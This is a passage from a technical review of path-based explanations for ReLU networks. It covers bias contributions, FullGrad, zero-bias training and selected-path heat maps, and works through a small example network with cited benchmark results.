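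Inside this region, the output is $-2x_1 + 5$, so $x_2$ has no effect on it. But $x_2$ appears in two of the three conditions, so it helps determine whether the formula applies. The path totals at (1, 4) don't contain this information.

Chu and colleagues trained networks with ten hidden neurons to tell apart two kinds of clothing in small grayscale images. Of the 1,024 possible activation patterns, 78 occurred in the network for ankle boots and bags, and 23 in the one for coats and pullovers. About half the test images had the same explanation as their nearest neighbor, because both images fell in the same region. With thousands of neurons, two images probably share a region far less often, so an explanation for a region would cover little more than a single image.

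OpenBox gives the exact coefficient of every input, but it merges all paths from the same input into that coefficient and all biases into one constant per class. The 5 in the example is the sum of 0, +4, +2 and −1, and the formula doesn't show which neurons these came from. The unwrapping method of Sudjianto and colleagues has the same limits.

### One number per pixel

*OMENN* (Wróbel, Janusz and colleagues, 2024) assigns the bias contributions to pixels as well. For each input, it produces a single matrix with one number per pixel, and the numbers add up to the class score. In a ReLU network, a pixel's number is its gradient×input, summed over the color channels, plus a share of the bias contributions.

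Wróbel and colleagues find these shares by adding an extra channel to the image, in which every value is 1, and turning each bias into weights on this channel. In a convolution, they split the bias evenly among the positions that the filter covers. For example, if a 3 × 3 filter in the first layer contributes 0.9 to the score through its bias at one position, each of the nine pixels receives 0.1, regardless of its brightness. Biases in later convolutions go through the same split at every layer back to the input, so they spread over larger patches.

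The even split is a convention. Any other split would add up to the same score, and the path sum gives no reason to prefer one. The matrix also doesn't show which neuron or layer a bias contribution came from.

Some loss is unavoidable with one number per input. A linear function of $D$ inputs has $D + 1$ coefficients, counting the constant. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that a map with $D$ numbers cannot, in general, both stay the same throughout a linear region and contain enough information to recover the output. OMENN's matrix gives the output but changes within a region, while OpenBox's coefficients stay the same within a region and need the additional constant to give the output.

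Before showing their pictures, Wróbel and colleagues drop all negative values, remove outliers and smooth the rest, so the displayed values no longer add up to the score.

They tested the method on FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. OMENN scored 0.71 for VGG-16, compared with 0.55 for gradient×input, on a measure of how well each part's estimated importance matches its actual importance. A second test replaced random sets of features in ordinary photographs and measured how well the explanations tracked the scores. OMENN scored 0.023 for VGG-16 on this test, about the same as the plain gradient at 0.021 and well below the 0.065 of Grad-CAM, a method based on a late convolutional layer. The two tests give conflicting results, so they don't establish that adding the bias shares makes a better explanation.

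### Measuring how much cancels

Positive and negative path contributions can cancel in the ordinary total. To see how much they cancel, we run the network once to find its gates and freeze them. Then we replace every input, weight and bias by its absolute value and run the network forward again. No terms can cancel in this second run, so the result is the sum of the absolute values of all active path contributions.

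At (1, 4), neuron $a$ is 1 + 4 + 0 = 5 and neuron $b$ is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. Neuron $c$ is then 5 + 9 + 2 = 16, and the output is 16 + 1 = 17. Adding the eight path contributions in the table gives the same result: 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 17.

Together with the actual output of 3, this gives the positive and negative totals separately. The positive contributions add up to (17 + 3)/2 = 10 and the negative ones to −(17 − 3)/2 = −7. At (1, 2), the total size is 6 and the output is 2, so the two totals are 4 and −2. The contributions cancel more at (1, 4) than at (1, 2), though networks that compute the same function can differ in how much their paths cancel.

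A backward pass with absolute weights and the same frozen gates does this for each starting point. It gives 2 for $x_1$, 8 for $x_2$ and 7 for the biases together. An input with no active paths would get 0, so this pass distinguishes it from $x_2$, whose contributions cancel.

Gonon and colleagues use a similar forward pass to compute path norms, but they set every input to 1 and count inactive paths too. For the example network, this gives 11 regardless of the input.

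They also show that the simple formula fails for networks with max pooling, because a pooling neuron would pass on only its largest input and drop the other paths. To compute a path norm, they replace the maximum with a sum. To add up only the active paths, we should instead keep the connection that had the largest value in the original run, since a different one might be largest once all the numbers are positive.

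### Finding the largest paths

Backpropagation adds up alternative paths wherever they meet. Du and colleagues observe that addition can be replaced with another operation, as long as multiplication distributes over it. If we take the maximum instead of the sum, the same pass finds the largest path in time proportional to the number of connections. Du and colleagues describe an earlier method by Lu and colleagues (2020) that listed every path individually, which meant going through 40,000 paths in a language model with only two layers.

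A negative weight reverses the order of the path contributions it multiplies, so the best path up to a neuron may not be part of the best path overall. Du and colleagues therefore keep two candidates at each point, the most positive and the most negative, and swap them whenever a path crosses a negative weight.

We can do the same for path contributions, working forward from the inputs. At (1, 4), neuron $b$ receives contributions of +1 from $x_1$, +4 from $x_2$ and −4 from its bias. We keep the maximum, +4, and the minimum, −4. The connection to $c$ has a weight of −1, so the bias contribution becomes +4 and the contribution of $x_2$ becomes −4. Neuron $a$ sends $c$ another +4, also from $x_2$. The path from $x_2$ through $a$ and the path from the bias of $b$ therefore tie for the largest positive contribution to the output, and the path from $x_2$ through $b$ makes the most negative one.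 If we had kept only the maximum at $b$, we would have lost the bias path.

One path is rarely enough for an explanation. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact method for finding any number of the largest paths. It first finds the path with the largest absolute score, then groups all the others by where they first depart from it. Paths in the first group start elsewhere, those in the second share the starting point but differ at the next step, and so on. The largest path across these groups is the second largest overall. Splitting its group in the same way and again taking the largest remaining path gives the third, and the process can be repeated for more. The method reuses most of the work from the first pass, so finding each further path takes far less computation than a new pass.

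Xiong and colleagues score paths with LRP, but their search works with any score that is a product of one factor per step, as path contributions are. They note that the approach applies to any feedforward network.

The search is harder if we want the most important group of paths. Graph neural networks process connected items, such as people in contact with one another, and have many neurons for each item. An explanation should be a chain of people, so the search has to add up all the neuron paths along each chain before comparing chains. Combining sums with a maximum in this way prevents an exact search here, so Xiong and colleagues use an approximation with no guarantee of accuracy.

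In a simulated epidemic among 1,000 people, the approximate search found the top chain in 0.14 seconds and the top 1,000 in 86 seconds. An exhaustive search was estimated to take more than $10^{11}$ seconds. The top five chains included the true chain of infection about 94% of the time.

Xiong and colleagues also point out that the largest neuron path need not lie on the most important chain, because many weak paths can add up to more than one strong path. In a network with billions of active paths, even the largest may account for almost none of the output.

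To check how concentrated the paths are, Du and colleagues divide the size of each path by the total size of all paths and compute the entropy of these shares, $-\sum_p s_p \ln s_p$. The entropy is 0 if one path accounts for the whole total and highest if all paths are equally large. A backward pass can compute it without listing any paths by carrying two numbers per neuron instead of one.

The formula gives an entropy of about 1.77 for the contributions at (1, 4), roughly what six equally large paths would give. Seven paths contribute there, so the output is spread widely across them. Du and colleagues expected the entropy of a network's gradient to rise with the difficulty of the task, since a harder task might need more paths, but their experiments contradicted this.

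### Grouping by path length

Skip connections create paths of very different lengths. A residual block is a group of layers with a skip connection around it. In a network with 16 residual blocks, a path can go through each block or skip it, which gives $2^{16}$, or 65,536, possible routes. Only one route goes through all 16 blocks, and 92% go through between 5 and 11.

This suggests that most paths are fairly short, but some combinations stand for many more individual paths than others. Suppose 128 values pass from block to block and each block has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. From any value, there is one way to skip a block and 128 × 128 = 16,384 ways to go through it. About 99.9% of individual paths then go through all sixteen blocks. Neither count measures how much the paths contribute.

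To measure that, we can keep a separate total at each neuron for every path length, and shift each total to the next length when its paths pass through the neuron's gate. Take the example network at (1, 4) with an added skip connection of weight 0.5 from $x_2$ to the output, which raises the output from 3 to 5. Paths through no gates contribute +2 from the skip connection and −1 from the output bias. The only path through one gate starts at the bias of $c$ and contributes +2. Paths through two gates contribute −2 from the inputs and +4 from the biases of $a$ and $b$. The totals for lengths 0, 1 and 2 are +1, +2 and +2. For the network with 16 blocks, if we count blocks instead of gates, each neuron needs at most 17 totals.

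Du and colleagues found evidence of strong short paths in a six-layer version of the language model BERT. They looked at 670 sentences in which the model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The path with the largest gradient from the subject of the sentence mostly followed the skip connections until the last layer, where it went through the attention mechanism. This result covers only the strongest path's gradient, so the far more numerous long paths could still carry more in total.

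## How much of a prediction the bias paths carry

At (1, 4), the biases of the example network contribute +5 to an output of 3, while the inputs contribute −2. Biases can also contribute more than the entire output in large image classifiers. ResNet-50, a classifier with 50 layers of weights, gave the gazelle photograph used by Grabska-Barwińska a gazelle score of 18.3. At many cuts through the network, the neurons' terms summed to a negative number, so the biases of the later layers contributed more than 18.3.

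A large contribution doesn't necessarily affect which class the network predicts. If the bias paths add 50 to every class score, the ranking stays the same, but it may change if they add 1 to a single class. We can measure the effect on predictions by checking how often a classifier would still be right if its scores contained only part of the sum.

### Accuracy with part of the sum missing

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, split each class score into a total from the inputs and a total from the biases, with the gates frozen at the values they had for the image. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy was 90.9% with the full scores, 71.5% with the input totals alone, and 62.2% with the bias totals alone. All three figures come from the same trained model (Wang, 2021, *Robust Submodular Partitioning and Linear Models of Deep ReLU Networks*), so the differences do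 not come from retraining.

On CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, the bias totals alone still gave more than 30% accuracy, according to Wang and colleagues' 2024 review of gradient methods. Random guessing would give 1%.

The two partial accuracies on CIFAR-10 add up to more than 100%, so they are not shares of a whole. Many images must get the right answer both from the input terms alone and from the bias terms alone. An explanation based only on input terms still leaves out something the classifier needs, because without the bias terms the classifier gets almost 20 more images in every hundred wrong.

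The biases are the same for every image, so if every bias path were always active, the bias totals would never change, the same class would always win, and accuracy would be 10%. The rest of the 62.2% comes from the gates, which differ from image to image. The image and the biases both help to set the gates, so the bias totals depend on the image and the input totals depend on the biases. The experiment therefore can't separate what the image contributes from what the biases contribute, even though it separates the terms of the sum.

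The 2024 review links the importance of bias terms to the later layers of deep networks, where few neurons are active. This sparse activity shrinks the gradient with respect to the input, but it affects paths from late biases less because they pass through fewer gates.

### Passing bias contributions back to the inputs

A bias total has no location in the image, so it can't appear in a heat map of pixels. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes proposed dividing it among the pixels with a method they call bias back-propagation. Working from the output toward the input, the method sums the amounts passed down to each neuron from later neurons, adds the contribution of the neuron's own bias, and divides the result among the neurons or inputs that feed it. Sekhon (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, a talk about the paper, writes that the shares at every layer must add up to all the bias contributions collected so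 far. At the input layer, they add up to the total contribution of all the biases.

In the example network at (1, 4), the output bias passes −1 to $c$, which adds its own +2, leaving 1 to divide between $a$ and $b$. If every neuron divides its amount evenly, $a$ receives 0.5 and adds nothing, while $b$ receives 0.5 and adds 4. Each then splits its amount between the two inputs, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ each receive 2.5.

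Suppose instead that each neuron divides its amount in proportion to the size of the signals it receives. Neuron $c$ receives 3 from $a$ and −1 from $b$, so it passes 0.75 to $a$ and 0.25 to $b$. Neurons $a$ and $b$ each receive signals of size 1 from $x_1$ and 4 from $x_2$, so each passes a fifth of its amount to $x_1$ and the rest to $x_2$.

| Rule for dividing | Bias share of $x_1$ | Bias share of $x_2$ | $x_1$ with its input term | $x_2$ with its input term |
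|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 2.5 | 2.5 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| By size of signal | 1 | 4 | −1 | +4 |

Both rows add up to 3, but $x_1$ raises the output in one and lowers it in the other. Both rules are conventions, like OMENN's even split. The algebra determines each bias path's contribution, but no input lies on that path, so assigning the contribution to an input is an extra choice. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes studied several ways of dividing these contributions among the inputs, and Wang's dissertation compares three.

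They also present the bias shares as a separate explanation from the gradient, so the convention for dividing the biases is not hidden in a single number. *Playing the network backward* (2026) does not divide the biases. It adds each one as a "stub path" that ends at the neuron's bias, so the contribution stays where it arose.

### Why one number per input is not enough

No rule for dividing the biases among the inputs can, in general, produce a map that both stays the same throughout a linear region and contains enough information to recover the output. Srinivas and Fleuret proved this for any map with one number per input. They call the first property weak dependence and the second completeness. Their definition of completeness allows the output to be recovered by any formula that combines the map with the input.

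For the example network, a map with weak dependence can't have numbers that add up to the output at every input. Around (1, 4), the network computes $-2x_1 + 5$, which is 3 at (1, 4) and 4 at (0.5, 4). Both inputs are in the same linear region, so the map has the same numbers at both, and their sum can't equal both outputs.

Their theorem also rules out less direct formulas, such as multiplying each number in the map by its input before adding. Within a region, the map depends only on the region's linear function. That function has one more coefficient than the map has numbers, so two different functions must share the same map. A formula that recovered the output from only the map and the input would give both functions the same output throughout the region, which is impossible because they would then be the same function. In the example, $-2x_1 + 5$ and $-2x_1 + 1$ both have the gradient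 (−2, 0).

The counting step requires the map to change continuously with the coefficients. Without that condition, one could store two coefficients in a single number by interleaving their digits, then recover both. Nobody could read such a number as a measure of importance, so the exception has no practical value.

Srinivas and Fleuret show what goes wrong in practice with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies it by the difference between the two. Their example function equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. A small ReLU network that matches it in both regions is

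$$y = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1).$$

With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives attributions of (10, 6) at the point (4, 4), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). The input with the larger attribution changes from $x_1$ to $x_2$, although the same formula, $3x_1 + x_2$, applies at all three points.

The path sum explains the reversal. At (4, 4), the inputs contribute 12 and 4, and the biases of the two neurons contribute −2 and +2. Integrated Gradients adds the −2 to the first input and the +2 to the second, which gives 10 and 6. The bias contributions are constant throughout the region, but the input contributions shrink with the inputs, so the biases determine the order near the region's edge. Listing the two biases separately gives four numbers instead of two. The coefficients 3 and 1 are also constant in the region, and together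 with the bias contributions they recover the output exactly.

The theorem has exceptions. In a zero-bias network, the constant is 0 in every region, so one number per input is enough, and the gradient has both properties.

### The FullGrad map

A list with one entry for every input and every bias is complete, but it is far too long to look at. Srinivas and Fleuret condense it into a heat map called FullGrad. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of outputs, known as a channel. The filter has one bias, but it applies this bias at every position, and the contributions differ because the routes from each position to the output differ. They therefore form a picture of their own. FullGrad adds these pictures to the one from the inputs:

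$$S = \psi\left(x \odot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x}\right) + \sum_{l}\sum_{c} \psi\left(B_{l,c}\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $B_{l,c}$ is the grid of bias contributions for channel $c$ of layer $l$. The function $\psi$ takes absolute values, rescales each picture to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the image.

The entries would add up to the class score if the map left out $\psi$ and included the biases of the fully connected layers. But the absolute values in $\psi$ make evidence against the class count as importance, and the map omits the fully connected layers because their neurons have no position in the image. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore call the map approximate, and they acknowledge that it has the same limits as any other map with one number per pixel.

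Rescaling also gives every channel equal weight, whether its biases contribute 0.01 or 10 to the score. VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional channels, so the input picture is only one of 4,225. Almost three quarters of the channels are in the last six convolutional layers, where the grids are coarse. Grabska-Barwińska objects that FullGrad overemphasizes these low-resolution pictures.

Srinivas and Fleuret tested the map in two ways. In the first test, they blacked out the pixels ranked least important and measured how much the score of the top class changed. A good map should produce only a small change. They used VGG-16 with batch normalization on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The more common test removes the most important pixels, but black dots scattered over a picture disrupt a classifier's output wherever they are, and Srinivas and Fleuret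 found that several methods then did no better than random removal. When the least important pixels were removed instead, FullGrad changed the score least, ahead of Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

The second test involved removing the pixels rated most important from every image in CIFAR-100 and training a new classifier on what was left. If the missing pixels carried the information that matters, the new classifier should do badly. Removing pixels chosen by FullGrad lowered accuracy the most. Retraining avoids the problem with black dots but introduces another, because the new classifier can learn from cues the original one ignored, including the positions of the missing pixels.

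Both results favor FullGrad as a heat map, but they are weaker evidence about biases. Unlike its competitors, FullGrad includes bias contributions and also combines pictures from every convolutional layer. Grad-CAM uses one late layer, and the other methods use only the input. Either difference could explain the improvement.

### Removing the biases themselves

Grabska-Barwińska tested whether biases matter by setting them to zero in more than 20 trained ImageNet classifiers and running the networks again, which can also change the gates. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes instead left the bias terms out of the sum, keeping the gates fixed from a run of the complete network.

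In the example network at (1, 4), setting every bias to zero leaves $a$ at 3 but raises $b$ from 1 to 5. Neuron $c$ then receives 3 − 5 = −2 and switches off, so the output is 0. At (1, 2), neuron $b$ is off because of its bias of −4. With every bias set to zero, $b$ outputs 3, which again turns $c$ off.

| | At (1, 4) | At (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the complete network | 3 | 2 |
| Input terms only, gates frozen | −2 | +1 |
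| Bias terms only, gates frozen | +5 | +1 |
| Output after setting every bias to zero | 0 | 0 |

The last line can't be read off any row of the path sum. Without the biases, $b$ receives more than $a$ does for any two positive inputs, so $c$ stays off and the output is always 0. The bias terms at (1, 4) total +5, but removing the biases lowers the output by only 3.

In the survey, setting the biases to zero ruined the accuracy of most of the classifiers. The six exceptions were AlexNet, CaffeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and two versions of Google's InceptionV1. They were the only classifiers in the survey without batch normalization, and five of them lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy.

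Removing the biases did change the outputs of these six. Their class scores were close to the original scores multiplied by a constant below 1, so the classes mostly kept their ranking, but the predictions became less certain.

In networks with batch normalization, the biases also subtract each neuron's average over the training data. Setting them to zero removes this centering, which probably makes many neurons switch on or off for the wrong images. If accuracy collapses for this reason, that shows that the trained weights depend on the biases, but not that the task requires them.

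Grabska-Barwińska checked this by gradually shrinking the biases while training the rest of the network to reproduce its original outputs. VGG-16 recovered all of its accuracy, and ResNet-50, which does use batch normalization, recovered more than 99% of its accuracy.

### Do better sums make better heat maps?

The retrained ResNet-50 allowed a direct test of completeness. With no biases left, the neurons' terms at each layer added up to the gazelle score, now 20.2. In the original network, these sums had differed widely from layer to layer, and large areas of the heat maps had switched sign.

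Grabska-Barwińska attributes the switching to biases, which let a neuron's output fall as the signal it carries rises. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(10 - x)$, its outgoing weight is −1 and the output bias is +10. For any $x$ below 10, the network's output is $x$. At $x = 3$, the neuron outputs 7 and contributes −7, and the output bias brings the total back to 3. A heat map of this layer would be negative even though increasing the input raises the output. A single ReLU neuron can't do this without a bias, because with a negative incoming weight it would output 0 for every positive $x$.

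To measure a map's quality, Grabska-Barwińska removed pixels, starting with the least important, until the predicted class changed, and recorded how much of the image had been removed. With a better map, more pixels can be removed before the class changes. The baselines were maps the same method made for other images, which are equally smooth or speckled but highlight the wrong places.

By this measure, the signed maps of most layers improved once the biases were removed. The maps of the top two layers, which were already the best, did not improve. Maps that show only the size of each term, as most methods' maps do, improved little in any layer. With the best of these, about 10% more of the image could be removed than with mismatched maps, with or without biases, compared with about 2% for the plain gradient.

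The same test helps explain FullGrad's success. In VGG-16, maps of the neurons' own terms beat maps of the bias terms in every layer. Summing the neuron maps from the top three layers was enough to beat FullGrad, and including the input terms made the result worse. Grabska-Barwińska concludes that FullGrad works because it combines layers, not because its underlying sum is exact.

Two details limit this conclusion. The comparison used a version of FullGrad that combined the bias terms by layer instead of by channel, which differs slightly from the original method. The result favors totals taken partway through the network, but it doesn't separate the effect of inputs from that of biases, because a neuron's term includes both input paths and bias paths.

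### Training without biases

If biases cause the difficulty and networks can work without them, one remedy is to train networks that have none. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, trained three ImageNet classifiers both with and without biases. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, did the same on four datasets. Because batch normalization creates biases, a zero-bias network must omit it or use a substitute that adds none. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores.

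| Network and data | Source | Accuracy with biases (%) | Without biases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet (top-5) | Hesse and colleagues | 79.21 | 78.54 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet (top-5) | Hesse and colleagues | 90.44 | 90.25 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (top-5) | Hesse and colleagues | 92.56 | 91.12 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Geng and colleagues | 88.12 | 88.27 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | Geng and colleagues | 89.10 | 89.02 |
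| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Geng and colleagues | 67.62 | 67.33 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Geng and colleagues | 75.37 | 73.82 |

Training without biases lowers accuracy most for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, by about 1.5 percentage points, and the drop is close to zero on the smaller datasets. Hesse and colleagues find such small drops hard to reconcile with the importance that Wang, Zhou and Bilmes attribute to biases. But the two experiments measure different things. A network trained with biases comes to depend on them, so its scores become less accurate when the bias terms are removed, whereas a network trained without biases learns different weights.

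Without biases, the sum is shorter, and gradient×input accounts for the whole output. It also equals Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. Multiplying the input by a positive number flips no gates, so the gradient is the same along the line from zero to the input. Its average along that line is therefore the gradient at the input, and one backward pass replaces the 20 to 300 that Integrated Gradients usually takes. Hesse and colleagues found that the two methods differed by 79% to 98% on average on ordinary networks. On zero-bias networks, they differed by at most 1.2%, because the software only approximates the average.

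Explanations take less computation on a zero-bias network, but there is little sign that they are better. Hesse and colleagues blurred the least important pixels of each image step by step and tracked the score of the correct class, which should stay high if the attribution map is good. On the zero-bias AlexNet, gradient×input and Integrated Gradients both scored 7.38, while the plain gradient scored 3.87 and a random map 3.81. On the ordinary AlexNet, Integrated Gradients scored 7.57. The two networks start from different scores, so this small gap means little, but the zero-bias network did score lower.

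Speed matters most when explanations are part of training. Some methods penalize a network during training if it relies on the wrong inputs, which requires a new explanation at every step. Hesse and colleagues tried this with medical survey data, predicting who would be alive ten years later from training sets of only 100 people. A competing method, Expected Gradients, needed about 32 gradient computations per step to match the accuracy their zero-bias network reached with one. They estimate that this many computations would make training ResNet-50 on ImageNet about 130 times slower. With still more computation, Expected Gradients did slightly better than the zero-bias network.

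The predictions of zero-bias networks also don't depend on contrast. If we multiply every pixel by 0.25, every class score is multiplied by 0.25 too, so the ranking stays the same. Geng and colleagues found that this change cut the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from 67.62% to 19.86%, while the zero-bias version stayed at 67.33%. Adding low-contrast images to the training data made ordinary networks about as accurate as zero-bias ones, except at extremely low contrast.

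Geng and colleagues also prove that if two images share an activation pattern and a predicted class, the network predicts that class for every blend of the two. They list this as an advantage of removing biases, but the same proof works with biases, because the linear regions of ordinary ReLU networks are convex too. The guarantee is also rarely useful. They found such pairs easily in networks with 30 neurons, which were right only about 30% of the time, and found none in networks with accuracy above 90%.

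The insensitivity to contrast also limits what a zero-bias network can compute. Along any ray that starts at zero, each of its scores is a fixed number times the distance from zero, so the network can't put a faint input in one class and a strong input in the same direction in another. This is usually harmless for photographs, since dimming a picture of a gazelle doesn't change the correct label. It could rule out the right answer for a blood test, where the same substance is normal at one level and dangerous at another. For example, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(5 - x)$ outputs 3 at $x = 2$ and 0 at $x = 7$. No zero-bias network with $x$ as its only input can produce both outputs.

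Without biases, a network gives an input of all zeros a score of 0 for every class, whatever the training data, so a black image gets the same probability for each class. Hesse and colleagues point out that gradient×input also tends to attribute little of the prediction to pixels near zero, even when they matter, so the explanation depends on which color the data represents as zero.

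## Choosing a few paths to explain one prediction

The path sum of an image classifier is too long to read, and shorter versions such as gradient×input merge paths whose contributions cancel, like the two from $x_2$ in the example network at (1, 4). Lim and colleagues instead keep a few neurons in each layer and use only the paths that run through them. This makes the explanation easier to read, but its terms no longer add up to the output.

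### Sets of neurons

Lim and colleagues define a path as a connected set of hidden neurons, so one path can cover many routes. A path is one-way if it has at most one neuron per layer, and multi-way otherwise. It is complete if it includes at least one neuron from every hidden layer, and incomplete otherwise. "Complete" here is unrelated to the completeness of an explanation.

In the example network, {a, c} and {b, c} are one-way and complete, {a, b, c} is multi-way and complete, and {c} is incomplete. The set {a, b} doesn't qualify because no connection links its two neurons.

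Every complete set has its own linear model. For a one-way set, this consists of the input paths through its neurons plus the path from the first neuron's bias. For a multi-way set, it is the sum of the models of all the one-way complete sets inside it:

- {a, c} gives $-x_1 + x_2$.
- {b, c} gives $-x_1 - x_2 + 4$.
- {a, b, c} gives $-2x_1 + 4$.

If any neuron in the set is off, the model's output counts as 0. None of the three models includes the bias of $c$ or the output bias, which together add 1 when $c$ is on.

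A small set of neurons can still contain a huge number of paths. VGG-16 has 15 hidden layers, so a set with five neurons in each could contain up to $5^{15}$, or about 30 billion, paths. The method therefore shortens the list of neurons much more than the list of paths.

### The selection algorithm

The algorithm explains one class at a time, called the target, and works backward from the output. For each neuron $i$ in the last hidden layer and each class $k$, it computes the contribution $C_{ik}$, which is the neuron's output times the total weight of its routes to that class's score. A softmax turns these contributions into a share for the target $t$:

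$$s_i = \frac{e^{C_{it}}}{\sum_k e^{C_{ik}}}.$$

The algorithm keeps the neurons with the largest shares, up to a maximum number called the width. Each share must also exceed a threshold, which Lim and colleagues set at 1 divided by the number of classes. The algorithm then moves back one layer and repeats the calculation, counting only routes through the neurons it has kept. It stops after a chosen number of layers, called the depth, and keeps every active path below that point.

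A closed neuron contributes 0 to every class, so its share equals the threshold and the algorithm never selects it. The same is true of a neuron that adds 5 to every class score. With ten classes, however, a neuron that lowers the target's score by 1 and every other score by 5 has a share of 0.86, above the threshold of 0.1. The algorithm thus selects neurons that favor the target over other classes, even if they lower the target's own score.

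Because the algorithm works backward one layer at a time, it can also miss a strong path through a neuron it has already dropped from a later layer. The exact search by Xiong and colleagues avoids this, but it looks for single paths instead of sets of neurons.

Lim and colleagues run the algorithm on the example network at (1, 4) with a depth of 2 and a width of 1. The network has only one output, so they treat $y > 0$ as the positive class and give the negative class the same contributions with the opposite sign. The formula then gives shares of 0.9997 for $c$, 0.9975 for $a$ and 0.119 for $b$. The paper prints 0.982, 0.953 and 0.269 instead, which are the values the formula would give if the negative class's contributions were 0. With either set of shares, the algorithm keeps $c$ and $a$ and drops $b$. It would also drop $b$ at a width of 2, because both values of its share are below the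 threshold of 0.5.

### Consistent explanations and missing terms

The set {a, c} contributes −1 from $x_1$ and +4 from $x_2$, for a total of 3. This matches the network's output only by coincidence, because the two later biases still have to be added. They bring the kept part to 4, and the dropped set, {b, c}, contributes the remaining −1.

Lim and colleagues argue that dropping {b, c} makes the explanation more consistent. With the later biases included, {a, c} predicts the positive class, and they say {b, c} predicts the negative class, although the value of {b, c} at (1, 4) is exactly 0, on the boundary. They think unwrapping mixes reasons for the prediction with reasons against it because it combines the two sets.

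Selecting a few paths can make explanations more stable. The network's formula changes between (1, 2) and (1, 4) because neuron $b$ switches on, but the formula for {a, c} is the same at both inputs, so both get the same explanation.

However, the network's output depends on $x_2$ at (1, 2) but not at (1, 4), where neuron $b$ cancels its effect. If $x_2$ goes from 4 to 5, the output stays at 3, while the kept part plus the later biases rises from 4 to 5. The two explanations agree only because both omit $b$, which causes the difference.

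In larger networks, selection can also make explanations less stable. Suppose the width is 1 and two neurons in a layer have almost equal shares. A slight change in the input can reverse their order, which switches the explanation from one neuron to the other. This can happen without any gate flipping, so the explanation changes even though the network still computes the same linear function.

As further evidence of consistency, Lim and colleagues counted how often the algorithm selected each neuron for images of a given class. It selected some neurons very often and most others rarely or never, and the most frequently selected neurons differed even between similar classes such as husky and red fox. But the algorithm ranks neurons partly by their weights toward the target class, which are the same for every image, so some of this regularity comes from the selection rule.

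One remedy for the missing terms is to report them as a remainder. At (1, 4), the explanation would then be +3 from {a, c}, +1 from the later biases and −1 from everything else, for a total of 3. The remainder can hide cancellation too. The dropped paths contribute −1, −4 and +4, so their total size is 9, more than half of the 17 for the whole network. Reporting this size as well would show how much the explanation leaves out. Both numbers can be computed without listing every path.

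How much to keep is a choice. *NPC* (2022) selects the most relevant neurons in each layer, with one parameter controlling how many, and notes that selecting all neurons loses no information. *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) keeps every active path and bias and reproduces each prediction exactly.

### Parts of a picture

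Lim and colleagues adapted a trained VGG-16 to ten ImageNet classes for their experiments on photographs. Their heat maps show the input terms, but not the biases, of the selected set's linear model.

For a photograph of a fox, each of several neurons that the algorithm had kept in the last hidden layer gave a separate explanation. One highlighted the fox's eyes and another its ear. In a picture of two huskies, one explanation highlighted the dog on the left and another the dog on the right. These explanations have no paths in common, because every input path passes through exactly one neuron in the last hidden layer.

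The method can also explain a wrong answer. The network classified a photograph of a mantis as a prison and ranked mantis second. The explanation for "prison" highlighted parts of the background that look like bars, and Lim and colleagues conclude that this resemblance caused the mistake. The heat map makes this plausible, but painting over the background and running the network again would test it directly. A few pictures also can't show how often the explanations are this clear.

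### Insertion and deletion tests

To compare methods on many images, Lim and colleagues used two standard tests, insertion and deletion. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines both. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, the most important first. Deletion starts from the original image and sets pixels to zero in the same order. Both tests track the class score and measure the area under its curve. A good explanation should have a large area for insertion and a small one for deletion.

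| Network and test | Selected paths | Gradient×input | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, insertion | 0.936 | 0.883 | 0.928 (Guided Grad-CAM) |
| VGG-16, deletion | 0.179 | 0.215 | 0.168 (Blur Integrated Gradients) |
| ResNet-18, insertion | 0.805 | 0.689 | 0.762 (Guided Grad-CAM) |
| ResNet-18, deletion | 0.179 | 0.180 | 0.172 (Integrated Gradients) |
| Small network on CIFAR-10, insertion | 0.833 | 0.742 | 0.790 (Integrated Gradients) |
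| Small network on CIFAR-10, deletion | 0.239 | 0.142 | 0.142 (gradient×input) |

Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with a modified gradient, and Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred image instead of a black one. The most informative comparison is with gradient×input, which uses the same kind of linear model but includes all active paths. Selecting paths improved the insertion score on all three networks. It improved the deletion score on VGG-16, left it almost unchanged on ResNet-18 and made it considerably worse on CIFAR-10.

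Lim and colleagues attribute the poor deletion score to the small CIFAR-10 images, in which the object fills much of the picture. They add that a different depth makes the score competitive, so a setting that works well for insertion may not suit deletion. The best width also depends on the depth. A small width works best when selection covers only the last few layers, because a larger one brings in less important neurons, but a larger width can help when selection covers many layers.

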